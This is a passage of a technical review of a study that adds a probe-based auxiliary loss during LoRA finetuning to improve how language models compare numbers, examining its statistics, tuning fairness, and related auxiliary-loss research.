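| α (magnitude loss) | 0 and 13 values from 0.01 to 100 | 0 |
| β (comparison loss) | 0 and 13 values from 0.01 to 100 | 0.02 |
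| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Depth of the probed layer | 10 to 100 percent, in steps of 10 | 90 percent |

The researchers were right to select settings by the written answers, because the probe's accuracy could keep rising with β while the text got worse. The grid has 14 × 14 × 10 = 1,960 combinations of α, β and depth for each learning rate. A run took about an hour on the researchers' single GPU, so covering all of them for one model would have taken nearly twelve weeks per learning rate. The paper doesn't explain how they narrowed this down, so it is unclear how thorough the search was. It reports one set of chosen values for all seven models.

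It also gives no scores for the settings that were not chosen. At 95 percent accuracy, the standard error on 1,600 pairs is about half a percentage point. For a single model, the validation set could therefore hardly distinguish β = 0.02 from 0.01 or 0.05 unless their accuracies differed substantially. The chosen β is also the second-smallest nonzero value tested, and one below 0.01 might have worked as well. The sensible reading is that a small β worked and that another task needs its own search.

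*Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar weight in a related method. It added heads that predict tokens further ahead than the next one, so that the model would learn a phrase such as "ribonucleic acid", which takes up five tokens in Llama 3, as a unit. Distant tokens are hard to predict, so the heads' losses were larger than the main loss, and training tended to reduce them at the expense of the main loss. The paper therefore multiplied the extra losses by 0.01 and lowered this weight over the course of training, so that training ended with a focus on the next token. A comparison probe that is already accurate has a small loss, so this reason for a low weight applies less to the number task. The declining schedule would still be easy to try there. It would also be easy to follow the paper's advice to log the main and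 extra losses separately, without the weights, since the total can fall even after the text loss has started to rise.

### Why the magnitude loss did not help

The search set α to zero, removing the magnitude loss from the final objective. Yuchi and colleagues found that a positive α lowered written accuracy even with β = 0, so redundancy with the comparison loss alone doesn't explain the result. They presume the magnitude loss had nothing left to improve, because the regression probes could already read magnitudes very accurately from the synthetic prompts. They think it might help on scientific papers, where the probes' typical error was much larger.

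An experiment on multiplication fits this explanation. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. With the text loss alone, it got about 1 percent of the products right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. The two-layer model learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the middle digits, which depend on many pairs of input digits.

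They then added a regression loss for a running sum. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two factors, counted from the right and starting at zero. The running sum for digit k of the product is

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1

In 12 × 34, the sum for the last digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The sum for the middle digit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. The sum for the first digit is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408. Bai and colleagues attached a linear head to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained the linear heads to predict ĉₖ, the sum for each digit including any carry, as the model wrote that digit. They multiplied the average squared error of these predictions by a weight and added it to the text loss. The same two-layer model then reached 99 percent accuracy.

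Before this loss was added, linear probes read the running sum much less accurately from the model that failed than from one that had learned to multiply by another method. The regression loss therefore supplied a quantity that the model lacked and needed for the next digit, whereas the model in the number task already encoded the magnitudes.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the magnitudes were not accurate enough for close pairs, where the comparison is difficult. For Mistral-7B on the synthetic prompts, the median error of 2.3 percent is about 0.033 in base-2 logarithms, while 570 and 580 differ by only 0.025. Squaring that error gives only about 0.001, but the search included values of α up to 100, which would have raised it to 0.1.

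The magnitude loss may also have been training the wrong step. It acts on the tokens of the two numbers, a and b, but a model that represents both magnitudes perfectly there still has to bring them to the colon and compare them. The comparison loss trains that step directly. One could test this with a regression loss at the colon for log₂(a/b), since its sign gives the answer and its size shows how close the numbers are. Yuchi and colleagues had already fitted probes for this ratio, which compared the numbers more accurately than two separate magnitude estimates did, but they don't report using it as a training loss.

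### Training the probe or freezing it

Yuchi and colleagues update the probe along with the model. The alternative is to fit the probe first and then freeze it. The probe loss then still sends a gradient into the hidden states, but the probe's parameters w and b stay the same.

With a frozen probe, the probe loss on the training pairs can fall only if the hidden states change. The disadvantage is that the hidden states must represent the comparison along the direction that worked before finetuning. If finetuning on text would make the comparison clearer along another direction, the probe loss counteracts that change.

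A probe that keeps training alongside the model can find a better direction as the hidden states change, but it can also lower the loss in place of the model. The gradient for its weights is β(σ(z) − y)h, so a mistake moves the boundary as well as moving h towards the correct side of it. If the probe already classifies most pairs correctly, making w and b somewhat larger raises its confidence on every pair and reduces the average loss, without correcting any mistakes or changing the hidden states. Fitting the probe before finetuning limits this, because the probe has then already made most of the improvement it can make alone.

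Chen and colleagues first trained four heads, with the rest of the model frozen, on 100,000 examples whose answers the model had written itself. They then generally kept the heads frozen while finetuning the model, and discarded them afterwards. The resulting models did better than conventionally finetuned ones on tasks such as coding. But the heads had to suit the task. For material with an unfamiliar format, such as protein sequences, it helped to train the heads on the task's own data for one epoch before finetuning the model. A frozen probe for numbers would also have to suit its task, and an obvious precaution is to fit it on the exact prompts used in finetuning.

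There is a stronger reason to train the head jointly in the hallucination detector, because people will use the head after training. In probe-loss finetuning, the probe has no role after training, so the choice between training it and freezing it should depend only on which gives better written answers. Yuchi and colleagues report no run with a frozen probe. Adding one would take about one more GPU-hour per model at their settings, since the gradient formula is the same and the only change is to remove two sets of weights from the optimiser.

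## Comparing finetuning with and without the probe loss

Most of the improvement in the number task came from ordinary finetuning, which trains on text alone. Averaged over the seven models, written accuracy was 57.33 percent before finetuning, 91.61 percent after ordinary finetuning and 94.83 percent after probe-loss finetuning. Adding the probe loss therefore raised accuracy by 3.22 points, compared with 34.28 from ordinary finetuning.

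The study's abstract gives a different impression. In it, Yuchi and colleagues report "an additional 3.22% improvement in verbalized accuracy over base models", and they kept this wording in their March 2026 conference version. A base model is normally one that hasn't been finetuned, so a reader could easily conclude that the method raises accuracy from 57 to about 61 percent. The word "additional" is a hint that the right comparison is with ordinary finetuning.

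The 3.22-point gain in accuracy looks larger as a reduction in errors. The models got 8.39 percent of the questions wrong after ordinary finetuning and 5.17 percent wrong with the probe loss, so the probe loss removed 38.4 percent of the remaining errors. Across the seven models' 11,200 answers to the 1,600 test questions, the number of wrong answers fell from about 940 to about 580. The 38.4 percent reduction is large partly because ordinary finetuning left few errors. The same 3.22-point gain would have removed only 7.5 percent of the errors the models made before finetuning.

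### Results by model

The average hides large differences between the models. This table compares probe-loss finetuning with ordinary finetuning.

| Model | Gain from the probe loss (points) | Extra right answers out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.13 | +178 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | +3.62 | +58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OLMo-2-1124-7B and Qwen3-8B (average) | +2.8 | +44 |
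| Llama-2-7B | +0.12 | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.63 | −10 |
| Average of all seven | +3.22 | +52 |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accounts for about half of the total gain. Without it, the average gain falls to about 1.9 points. The median gain over all seven models is 2.81 points, which is a better estimate than the mean for a similar model.

The size of the original gap between probe and written answer did not predict how much a model gained from the probe loss. Llama-2 had the largest gap of the seven models and gained almost nothing, while the model that gained most had the second-smallest gap. This fits the earlier finding that much of the original gap came from positional biases and the one-example prompt, which ordinary finetuning can correct without the probe loss.

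To gain 11 points, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B must still have been getting at least 11 percent of the questions wrong after ordinary finetuning, which had therefore worked less well for it than average. The probe loss may be especially useful for a model that is slow to learn the task from text. The training settings may also have suited this model badly, or its one ordinary run may have happened to go poorly.

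### Sampling error

The test questions are a sample of all the number pairs that the researchers could have generated, and another 1,600 would have given slightly different accuracies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For n = 1,600, the standard error is 0.693 points at 91.61 percent and 0.554 points at 94.83 percent. If the two versions of a model had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.693² + 0.554²), or about 0.89 points. A difference would then have to exceed 1.96 times that, about 1.74 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

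The median gain is 2.81 points, so at least four of the seven gains pass this threshold. The changes for Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 are well below it. The threshold is higher for less accurate models, but it can't exceed 3.46 points, its value when both versions of a model are right half the time. The gains of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Mistral exceed even this maximum.

Both versions of each model in fact answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive test. Let r be the number of questions that only the probe-loss version got right, and s the number that only the ordinary version got right. Questions that both got right or both got wrong cancel out. The difference in accuracy is (r − s)/n, and its standard error is

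√(r + s − (r − s)²/n)/n

For a model with the average accuracies, r − s is about 52, and r + s could be from 52 to 217. If r + s is 52, the probe loss corrected 52 errors and introduced none, and the threshold for significance is about 0.87 points. If r + s is 217, the two versions had no errors in common, and the threshold is about 1.80 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's accuracy. Here that would be about 0.69 points, which gives a threshold of 1.36 points. Two finetuned versions of one model probably agree more than most of the pairs Wang studied, so the true threshold may be lower.

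The exact form of McNemar's paired test treats each question that only one version of the model got right as a coin toss. If the probe loss made no difference, r and s should be about equal. Llama-2's gain of two questions can't be significant under this test, because even the most favourable split, 2 to 0, would happen half the time by chance. Llama-3.1's loss of ten questions would be significant only if r + s was 20 or less. The p-value is 0.04 for a split of 5 to 15 and 0.052 for 6 to 16. The accuracies alone aren't enough to calculate r and s, which is a good reason to publish every answer or at least these two counts.

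The average gain of 3.22 points is also too large for the sampling of questions to explain. All seven models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, but even if their errors were perfectly correlated, the threshold for ruling out sampling error in the average would be about 1.74 points.

Predicting what would happen with other models is harder. If the seven models count as a random sample of similar models, the standard error of the average gain is about 1.5 points, mostly because of the one very large gain. With only seven models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 7 points. Because this interval includes zero, the results don't establish that the average effect on similar models is positive, though there are enough test questions to show that accuracy rose on average in these runs.

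### Variation between training runs

None of these calculations includes variation between training runs. Finetuning the same model again on the same data gives a somewhat different result, because LoRA's starting weights, the order of the examples and the dropout are random. Yuchi and colleagues report no repeated runs. They decoded greedily, so a finetuned model always gives the same answers to the same prompts, but a second finetuned model might have answered differently.

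This variation differs greatly between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, finetuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. On tasks scored by accuracy, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions to 18.22 points for one test of whether a sentence follows from another. (They call this a variance, but their formula takes the square root.) Larger training sets only weakly predicted a smaller spread.

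Runs with nearly the same accuracy also made different mistakes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5 percent of the questions. At that rate, two runs answering 1,600 questions with two possible answers would disagree on about 84, and only one run would be right on each of those. If two runs of Llama-3.1 differed that much, a net loss of ten questions would not be unusual.

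Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Learning Rate Matters*, where they finetuned more recent models with LoRA and several of its variants. They trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems three times at each setting. At the best learning rate for each method and batch size, the standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.26 to 0.79 points. Accuracy at those learning rates was only about 20 percent, so these standard deviations may not apply to a task where models score above 90 percent.

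With one run per version and a standard deviation of d points between runs, the variance of the difference is about 0.89² + 2d². The median gain of 2.81 points would not be significant if d were above about 0.8, and Mistral's gain would not be if d were above about 1.15. For the gain on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to lose significance, d would have to be nearly 4. Spreads like those on Gemma would therefore leave the median gain close to the threshold for significance. They would not explain the largest gain, although a single failed baseline run could.

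### Equal tuning

The two methods may also have had unequal chances in the hyperparameter search. With the magnitude loss switched off, the grid contains 130 combinations of a positive β and a probe depth for each learning rate, but only one setting with β = 0, because the depth makes no difference without a probe loss. This imbalance gives probe-loss finetuning many more chances to find a setting that works well, though it doesn't directly inflate the test scores, since the researchers chose the settings on separate validation pairs.

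The learning rate matters most in this comparison. Yuchi and colleagues report one learning rate, which they selected together with β, and don't say whether they separately tuned the rate for ordinary finetuning. Using the same rate for ordinary finetuning would favour the probe loss if the two methods work best at different rates.

*Learning Rate Matters* shows how misleading it can be to compare finetuning methods at a fixed learning rate. Many papers have proposed improvements to LoRA and reported large gains over the original. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 such papers presented results at a fixed learning rate. They tuned the learning rate separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants. On one model, the best rates for two methods differed by a factor of ten, but the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. On Llama-2-7B, which is also in the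 number study, they compared LoRA with four variants, and the scores differed by at most 0.43 points on mathematics and 1.75 on programming.

The choice of learning rate can easily outweigh an effect of 3 points. Ordinary LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, with the number study's batch size of 16, scored 15.48 percent at a learning rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 20.00 percent at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The number study used a different rank, task and model, so these scores don't show that its learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was too low.

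There is also reason to expect less distortion here than between LoRA variants, because some of those variants start from very different weights, whereas the probe loss leaves LoRA unchanged and adds a term with a weight of only 0.02. The best learning rates with and without the probe loss could well be similar. The greater risk may be that all seven models shared one set of hyperparameter values. A learning rate that works for most of them could be poor for one, and the probe loss might then partly compensate. That would produce a large gain for a single model, which is what the table shows.

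Training time can also make the comparison unfair. If the probe loss only makes the model learn faster, the model will be more accurate after three epochs, even though ordinary finetuning would catch up after six. Faster learning can be valuable, but it is a different benefit from higher final accuracy.

*Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) reports its comparison of auxiliary losses more fully, with results for every weight in the search, including those of the competing methods. Two of its own loss terms improved on the text loss alone at every weight. This is more convincing than a gain at a single chosen weight because it can't come from a lucky choice of weight. A similar table for β would show whether many values work or only 0.02.

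### One prompt, whole numbers and synthetic data

The comparison covers a narrow task with only positive exponents, and it includes only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yuchi and colleagues finetuned and tested on the version of their data in which both numbers start as whole numbers, and they worded every question the same way. They write that they should have varied the prompt format and the examples within the test set. They also leave open whether their results hold for real scientific text, where numbers come with units and context.

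Using a single prompt also makes the results look more certain than they are, because the standard errors don't include variation between prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If that applied here, the threshold of 1.74 points would rise to between 2.9 and 4.4, and the median gain would no longer exceed it. The standard errors are probably less understated for number comparison, which has one right answer and needs no AI judge.

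### Replications and a related test

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the comparison. The researchers have released their code, and the scientific text they used to study magnitudes is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The finetuning data are easy to generate from the paper's description. Each run takes about one GPU-hour, so repeating both versions for all seven models would take about 14 GPU-hours, or 70 with five seeds.

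The closest related experiment is in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026), which finetuned three models on addition in two ways. The first used the text loss alone. The second added losses that trained the hidden states to encode properties such as the length of the answer and the pattern of carries, though the models still wrote their answers as ordinary text. The second version also added a vector representing each number's value to the model's input, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the losses and the vectors.

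They then tested the models on numbers longer than those in training. For one model they also tried a third method, an "Abacus" scheme that marks which column each digit is in. The table gives the percentage of sums the models got completely right.

| Model and longest numbers in training | Training | Lengths seen in training | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Text only | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
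| | Auxiliary losses and number vectors | 97.69 | 26.65 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text only | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Auxiliary losses and number vectors | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
| | Abacus | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Text only | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |
| | Auxiliary losses and number vectors | 99.11 | 33.55 | 8.18 |

Llama-3.2-1B gained 3.25 points on numbers of familiar lengths, almost the same as the average gain in the number study, but only 0.10 points on numbers three or four digits longer. Lucie gained 0.51 points on familiar lengths, which is within the sampling error of about 0.66 points for tests of 2,000 questions, but it gained nearly 20 points on slightly longer numbers. A test on familiar lengths can therefore overstate the benefit of an auxiliary loss or miss most of it.

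Testing only on number lengths seen in training can also mislead about which of two methods is better. For Qwen3-0.6B, the auxiliary losses and number vectors beat Abacus by almost 7 points on those lengths, but Abacus was more than three times as accurate on the longest numbers. Yuchi and colleagues tested only lengths that were in the training data, so we don't know whether their gain would persist, shrink or grow on numbers with ten or more digits.

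### A fairer comparison

A fair test would give both methods the same number of tuning runs for each model. For example, each method could get 20 random combinations of learning rate and training time from the same ranges. The runs with a probe loss would also draw a random β and probe depth. The probe loss would therefore have more settings to explore in the same number of runs, and the comparison should include this disadvantage because it comes with the method. The researchers would pick the best combination for each method by written accuracy on the validation questions and also report all the others.

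They would then train each winning combination again with at least five new seeds, using the same seeds and order of examples for both methods. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, using five seeds instead of one reduces the contribution of this variation to the standard error of the difference from 1.13 points to 0.51. The whole procedure would take 50 runs per model, or about 50 GPU-hours if runs take as long on average as those in the number study.

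*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* tests a model against itself as part of its method, and the repeated baseline runs also allow this check. The researchers would compare baseline runs that differ only in their seeds, as if they came from two different methods. Any difference must be noise, so if such differences often turn out to be significant, the error bars are too small.

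The number of test questions should depend on the smallest gain worth detecting. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 8 percent of the questions, detecting a gain of one percentage point with 80 percent probability takes about 2.8² × 0.08/0.01², or roughly 6,300 questions. New number pairs are easy to generate, and the original team needed only about 25 minutes to test a model on 1,600 of them. Researchers who use fixed benchmarks can rarely add questions, and earlier work cited in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, shows that many standard test sets are too small for the effects that papers claim.

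For each model, the main result would be the paired difference in written accuracy with its confidence interval, computed from each question's average score over the seeds. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) similarly reports a confidence interval for each difference, along with exact McNemar tests. If the test set includes several versions of one question, such as both orders of the same two numbers, the analysis has to treat their answers as a group because they are related. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make standard errors more than three times too small. The library covers both paired and grouped data.

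Greedy answers can also miss improvements, because the correct number's probability can rise from 10 to 45 percent and still be lower than the wrong number's. A second measure could compare the probabilities the model gives to the two complete numbers. It should not replace written accuracy, since the aim is to improve what the model writes.

The test questions should include formats that were absent from training, such as numbers with ten to twelve digits, decimals, negative exponents, notation like 5.7e2, and questions that ask for the smaller number. A few hundred comparisons from scientific papers would show whether the gain extends beyond synthetic prompts. Results should be reported separately for each format, because a large gain on familiar questions could hide a loss on unfamiliar ones.

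Finally, the researchers should test both finetuned versions on unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and following instructions, to show that the probe loss does no extra harm. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test would usually miss a real one. With an equivalence test, the researchers instead decide beforehand how large a drop in score they would accept, say one point, and conclude that the probe loss is harmless only if the confidence interval rules out a larger drop. The comparison has to be with ordinary finetuning, since training on 8,000 number questions may damage other abilities even without a probe.

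## Finding out why accuracy rose

Yuchi and colleagues argue that a model answers comparisons more accurately when it represents them more clearly, and conclude that "better knowledge causally leads to better generation". They first found that models with better early-layer probes wrote better answers. To test whether the link was causal, they added the probe loss during finetuning, and the average accuracy of the written answers rose.

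That experiment measures how the extra loss affects accuracy, but it can't show why accuracy rose. A loss that makes the comparison clearer in the hidden states also trains the model on the right answer at a second place and changes how training proceeds. Any of these effects could have raised accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the model on both objectives at once and never intervened on its hidden states afterwards.

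### The early-layer correlation

Written accuracy correlated strongly with the average performance of probes on the first three layers, for both magnitude and comparison probes. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the best representations form near the top of the model, too late for the remaining layers to use them in a comparison. Models that form usable representations early would then have an advantage.

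The correlation is weak evidence for this. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and that threshold assumes the researchers chose three layers before they looked at the results. The two models with the highest written accuracy, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, come from the same family, so there are fewer than seven independent cases. The two with the lowest, Llama-2 and Mistral, mostly copied the position of the answer in the example, so their scores depend more on how they respond to a prompt than on what they encode about numbers.

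Ordinary finetuning also changes how the models rank by written accuracy. Mistral rises from last place to third, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B falls from second place to last. The rank correlation between written accuracy before and after ordinary finetuning is −0.14, so the two rankings are practically unrelated. Early-layer probes that closely track the ranking before finetuning can therefore hardly predict the ranking after it, and the accuracy after ordinary finetuning is the baseline that the probe loss is meant to improve on.

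The best position for the probe also seems at odds with the correlation. A probe at 90 percent depth gave the best written answers on the validation pairs, which is strange if representations near the top arrive too late. The probe's gradient does reach the earlier layers, but Yuchi and colleagues don't report whether the early hidden states improved. Two more training runs would test whether early representations are what matters. In the first, the probe's gradient would change the LoRA weights of only the first three layers. In the second, it would change those of every other layer up to the probe. If early representations are what matters, the first run should keep most of the gain and the second should lose it.

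Their accuracy figures are better evidence for their explanation. Subtracting a model's written accuracy after ordinary finetuning from its original probe's accuracy gives a rough measure of what the model still encodes but doesn't write. This gap is largest, at 13.3 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gained most from the probe loss. It is negative for Llama-3.1, whose written answers were already 1.6 points more accurate than its probe, and which was the only model to lose accuracy. Across the seven models, the correlation between the gap and the gain from the probe loss is about 0.8.

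This figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because it drops to about 0.4 without DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The remaining gap and the gain are also both calculated by subtracting the accuracy after ordinary finetuning, so a single baseline run that scored low by chance would make both look larger. Using separate baseline runs to calculate the gap and the gain would remove most of this problem.

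### Clearer hidden states or better use of them

If better internal knowledge explains the gain, the hidden states should encode the comparison more clearly after probe-loss finetuning than after ordinary finetuning. Yuchi and colleagues report no probe accuracies for the finetuned models. Fitting new probes to both finetuned versions would be quick, since training and evaluating the original probes took about 40 minutes per model.

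Finetuning doesn't always change what probes can read. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) probed a model that answers questions about diagrams, finetuned either its language model alone or its vision encoder as well, and then repeated the probing at every layer. The results were largely the same as before, including which parts of the image gave accurate probes. The researchers see promise in training the language model to make better use of signals it already has. They also warn that linear probes may have missed a change, and that their LoRA rank of 4 may have been too low to reorganise the hidden states.

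Answers can also improve during pretraining when a probe's score is already near its maximum. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, through eight stages of training. After 1,000 of 143,000 steps, linear probes could already read the target property almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size, but the output scores of the three largest models were still close to chance. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the AUROC of those scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over the rest of training. Most of that improvement must have come from something other than the property becoming easier to decode.

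The same could be true of the number task. If newly trained probes do equally well on both finetuned versions, a clearer linear representation can't explain the difference in their written answers. The later layers may instead have become better at using that representation.

The accuracy of some written answers suggests that the comparison itself improved. After probe-loss finetuning, Mistral answered 99.31 percent of the questions correctly, while its original probe was right on 96.44 percent. The finetuned model therefore did more than express what the probe could read, unless the probe had missed part of what the model already encoded. But Llama-3.1 became more accurate than its original probe after finetuning on text alone, so a model can exceed its original probe without a probe loss.

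### Answer supervision at a hidden layer

The comparison probe's label can be worked out from the correct text, and the probe reads the token from which the model starts writing that text. So the probe loss adds no information to the text loss, and any benefit must come from where and how it delivers the same information.

This makes the method a form of ordinary deep supervision. At 90 percent depth, the probe is so close to the output that its loss may work much like a second loss on the answer.

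The magnitude loss could have taught the models more about the numbers without revealing which was larger, but it lowered written accuracy. This suggests that accuracy rose because of deep supervision rather than a general benefit from numerical knowledge. The evidence is limited, because the magnitude loss may have had little left to improve.

A repeated label might help because, when both numbers begin with the same token, the text loss at the colon doesn't depend on the comparison, so the probe loss gives a cleaner signal there.

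Whether two numbers share a first token depends on how the model splits them. According to *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2 makes every digit a separate token, while Llama-3 groups up to three digits from the left. For Llama-3, "580" is therefore one token and "5.7 × 10²" still starts with "5", so the first token already shows which of the two numbers the model is writing.

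The hypothesis therefore predicts a benefit for Llama-2 and none for models with Llama-3's tokenizer. But Llama-2 gained only 0.12 points, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is built on Llama-3.1, gained 3.00.

There are also too few pairs with a shared first digit to explain the largest gain. If first digits are evenly spread, guessing on every such pair would produce errors on about 5.6 percent of the test set. Correcting all of them would give about half of the 11.13 points that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained. The shared token may still contribute to the gain in some models. The researchers could check this without new training by scoring the existing test answers separately for pairs with and without a shared first token.

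A more general test would put the same one-bit label at the output. Let P(correct) and P(wrong) be the probabilities that the model gives to the two complete numbers. The extra loss is

−log [P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong))]

If the model gives the correct number a probability of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.50, the correct number's fraction of the total is 0.474 and the loss is about 0.75. The loss falls only when the correct number becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. If this loss gives the same improvement as the probe loss after equal tuning, the benefit doesn't depend on supervising a hidden layer.

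### Losses on number tokens

Other researchers have already improved written numbers with extra losses at the output, though on different tasks. The ordinary text loss treats all wrong digits alike. If the right digit is 4 and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the other half goes to 5 or to 9. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, added a "number token loss" that grows with the distance from the right digit. In its main version, the loss for one digit is

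Σ pⱼ |y − vⱼ|

where y is the right digit, pⱼ is the probability of number token j and vⱼ is that token's value. In the example, the loss is 0.5 if the other half goes to 5 and 2.5 if it goes to 9. They multiplied it by 0.3 and added it to the text loss.

They trained the 220-million-parameter version of T5, an older language model, on a large set of mathematics questions. Its accuracy on new questions of the types seen in training rose from 64 to 75 percent. A 3-billion-parameter version improved from 13.5 to 17.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

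Zausinger and colleagues' most relevant comparison is with a regression head, which reads a number from hidden states much as a magnitude probe does. When models predicted how funny people had found a joke, the typical error was 2.01 with the text loss alone, 1.81 with the number token loss, and 1.82 with a regression head in place of written output. The number token loss, which is applied to the output, thus did about as well as a loss on a separate head. But they didn't use the head to improve written answers, so this isn't a direct test of a probe loss.

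The benefit was smaller in larger pretrained models. In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) finetuned five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The number token loss raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points over ordinary finetuning. Their own digit entropy loss, which pushes probability towards the right digit without measuring numerical distance, raised it by 1.7 to 3.8 points. These gains are about as large as the average gain of 3.22 points in the number task. The tasks are too different to rank the methods, but extra supervision at the output can evidently produce a gain of that size without a probe.

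The distance between digits may even be the wrong thing to teach. When Zheng and colleagues compared two versions of their loss in one model, average accuracy was 55.1 percent without a distance term and 54.3 percent with one. A distance term looks especially unsuitable for number comparison because it gives a low penalty to wrong answers that are close in value, and the models make most of their mistakes on close pairs. The one-bit loss above is a better match for the probe loss because it treats a wrong choice as wrong however close the numbers are.

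### Regularisation and learning rate

The probe loss could also help for a reason unrelated to numbers. Training went through the same 8,000 pairs three times, and a second objective can keep a model from fitting accidental features of its training texts, an effect called regularisation.

The extra loss may also act like a higher learning rate. With AdamW, multiplying the whole loss by a constant would change little, but adding a second loss can move the trainable weights further over the run if its gradients keep pointing in a similar direction while those of the text loss fluctuate. This would help a model whose learning rate was too low, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's may have been.

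Random labels are the obvious control, but how the researchers randomise them affects the strength of the probe's gradient. If they shuffled the labels once and fitted the probe to them before finetuning, the probe has enough weights to memorise most of them, so its gradient would be weak from the start. If they drew new labels at every step, the probe would be wrong about half the time, and its gradient would usually be stronger than with the real labels.

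A control that matches the real run more closely would keep the real probe and labels but randomly flip the sign of each example's gradient before it enters the model. The gradient on the hidden state would initially be the same size as in the real run, but it would be as likely to push towards the wrong answer as towards the right one. If accuracy still rose, the gain couldn't depend on correct labels.

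### A probe target that isn't the answer

In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025), the probe's target differs from the model's output, which rules out simple repetition of the answer. The data came from Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. At each time step, a recurrent network received the bird's last action and its distances to nearby obstacles in 180 directions, compressed to eight numbers. It then predicted the next eight numbers. A linear probe on the network's hidden state predicted the bird's height, vertical speed and angle. The training objective was the prediction loss plus λ times the probe's squared error.

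Zahorodnii trained 20 networks from different random seeds at each value of λ. The prediction loss on both training and test data fell as λ rose, and was still falling at λ = 64. At that value, a network predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without the probe loss. Other properties of the game, which weren't part of the probe loss, also became easier to decode than from an untrained network, but not with λ = 0.

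The networks also improved at running without new observations. When Zahorodnii stopped giving them observations from the game and fed their own predictions back to them instead, errors grew more slowly in those trained with the probe loss. This was true while the bird was flying between pairs of pipes, but not while it was passing through a pair.

These results support the idea that improving a hidden representation can improve a different output, but they also support the explanation from training dynamics. In the stability test, 62.5 percent of the larger networks trained with the probe loss reached the 500th pass through the data without training breaking down, compared with 10 percent of those trained without it. For the smaller networks, the shares were 30 and 7.5 percent. Some of the benefit may therefore come from steadier training, but the study did not include a run with shuffled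 targets, which would show how much.

The findings apply only partly to pretrained language models. The bird's exact height and speed came from the game's software, and a network without the probe loss had to infer them from distance readings. The probe loss therefore gave the network new information, whereas the label in the number task follows from the training text. The game networks also started from random weights. Zahorodnii suggested from the loss curves that the probe helps most early in training, when a network forms its basic representations, and could be phased out later. The language models in the number task were well past that early stage, since their original probes were right on 96 percent of pairs on average.

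*Number Cookbook* gives a more general reason for caution about results from models trained from scratch. In new models with 900 million parameters, splitting numbers into single digits gave better arithmetic than grouping them in twos or threes. Yang and colleagues then finetuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on a mixture of number tasks. Ordinary finetuning helped with many of the tasks, but finetuning worked less well when it also changed how the model split, ordered or positioned digits. On sums of decimals with up to four digits, the original model was right 90 percent of the time, the ordinarily finetuned model 96 percent, and the model switched to single digits during finetuning 33 percent.

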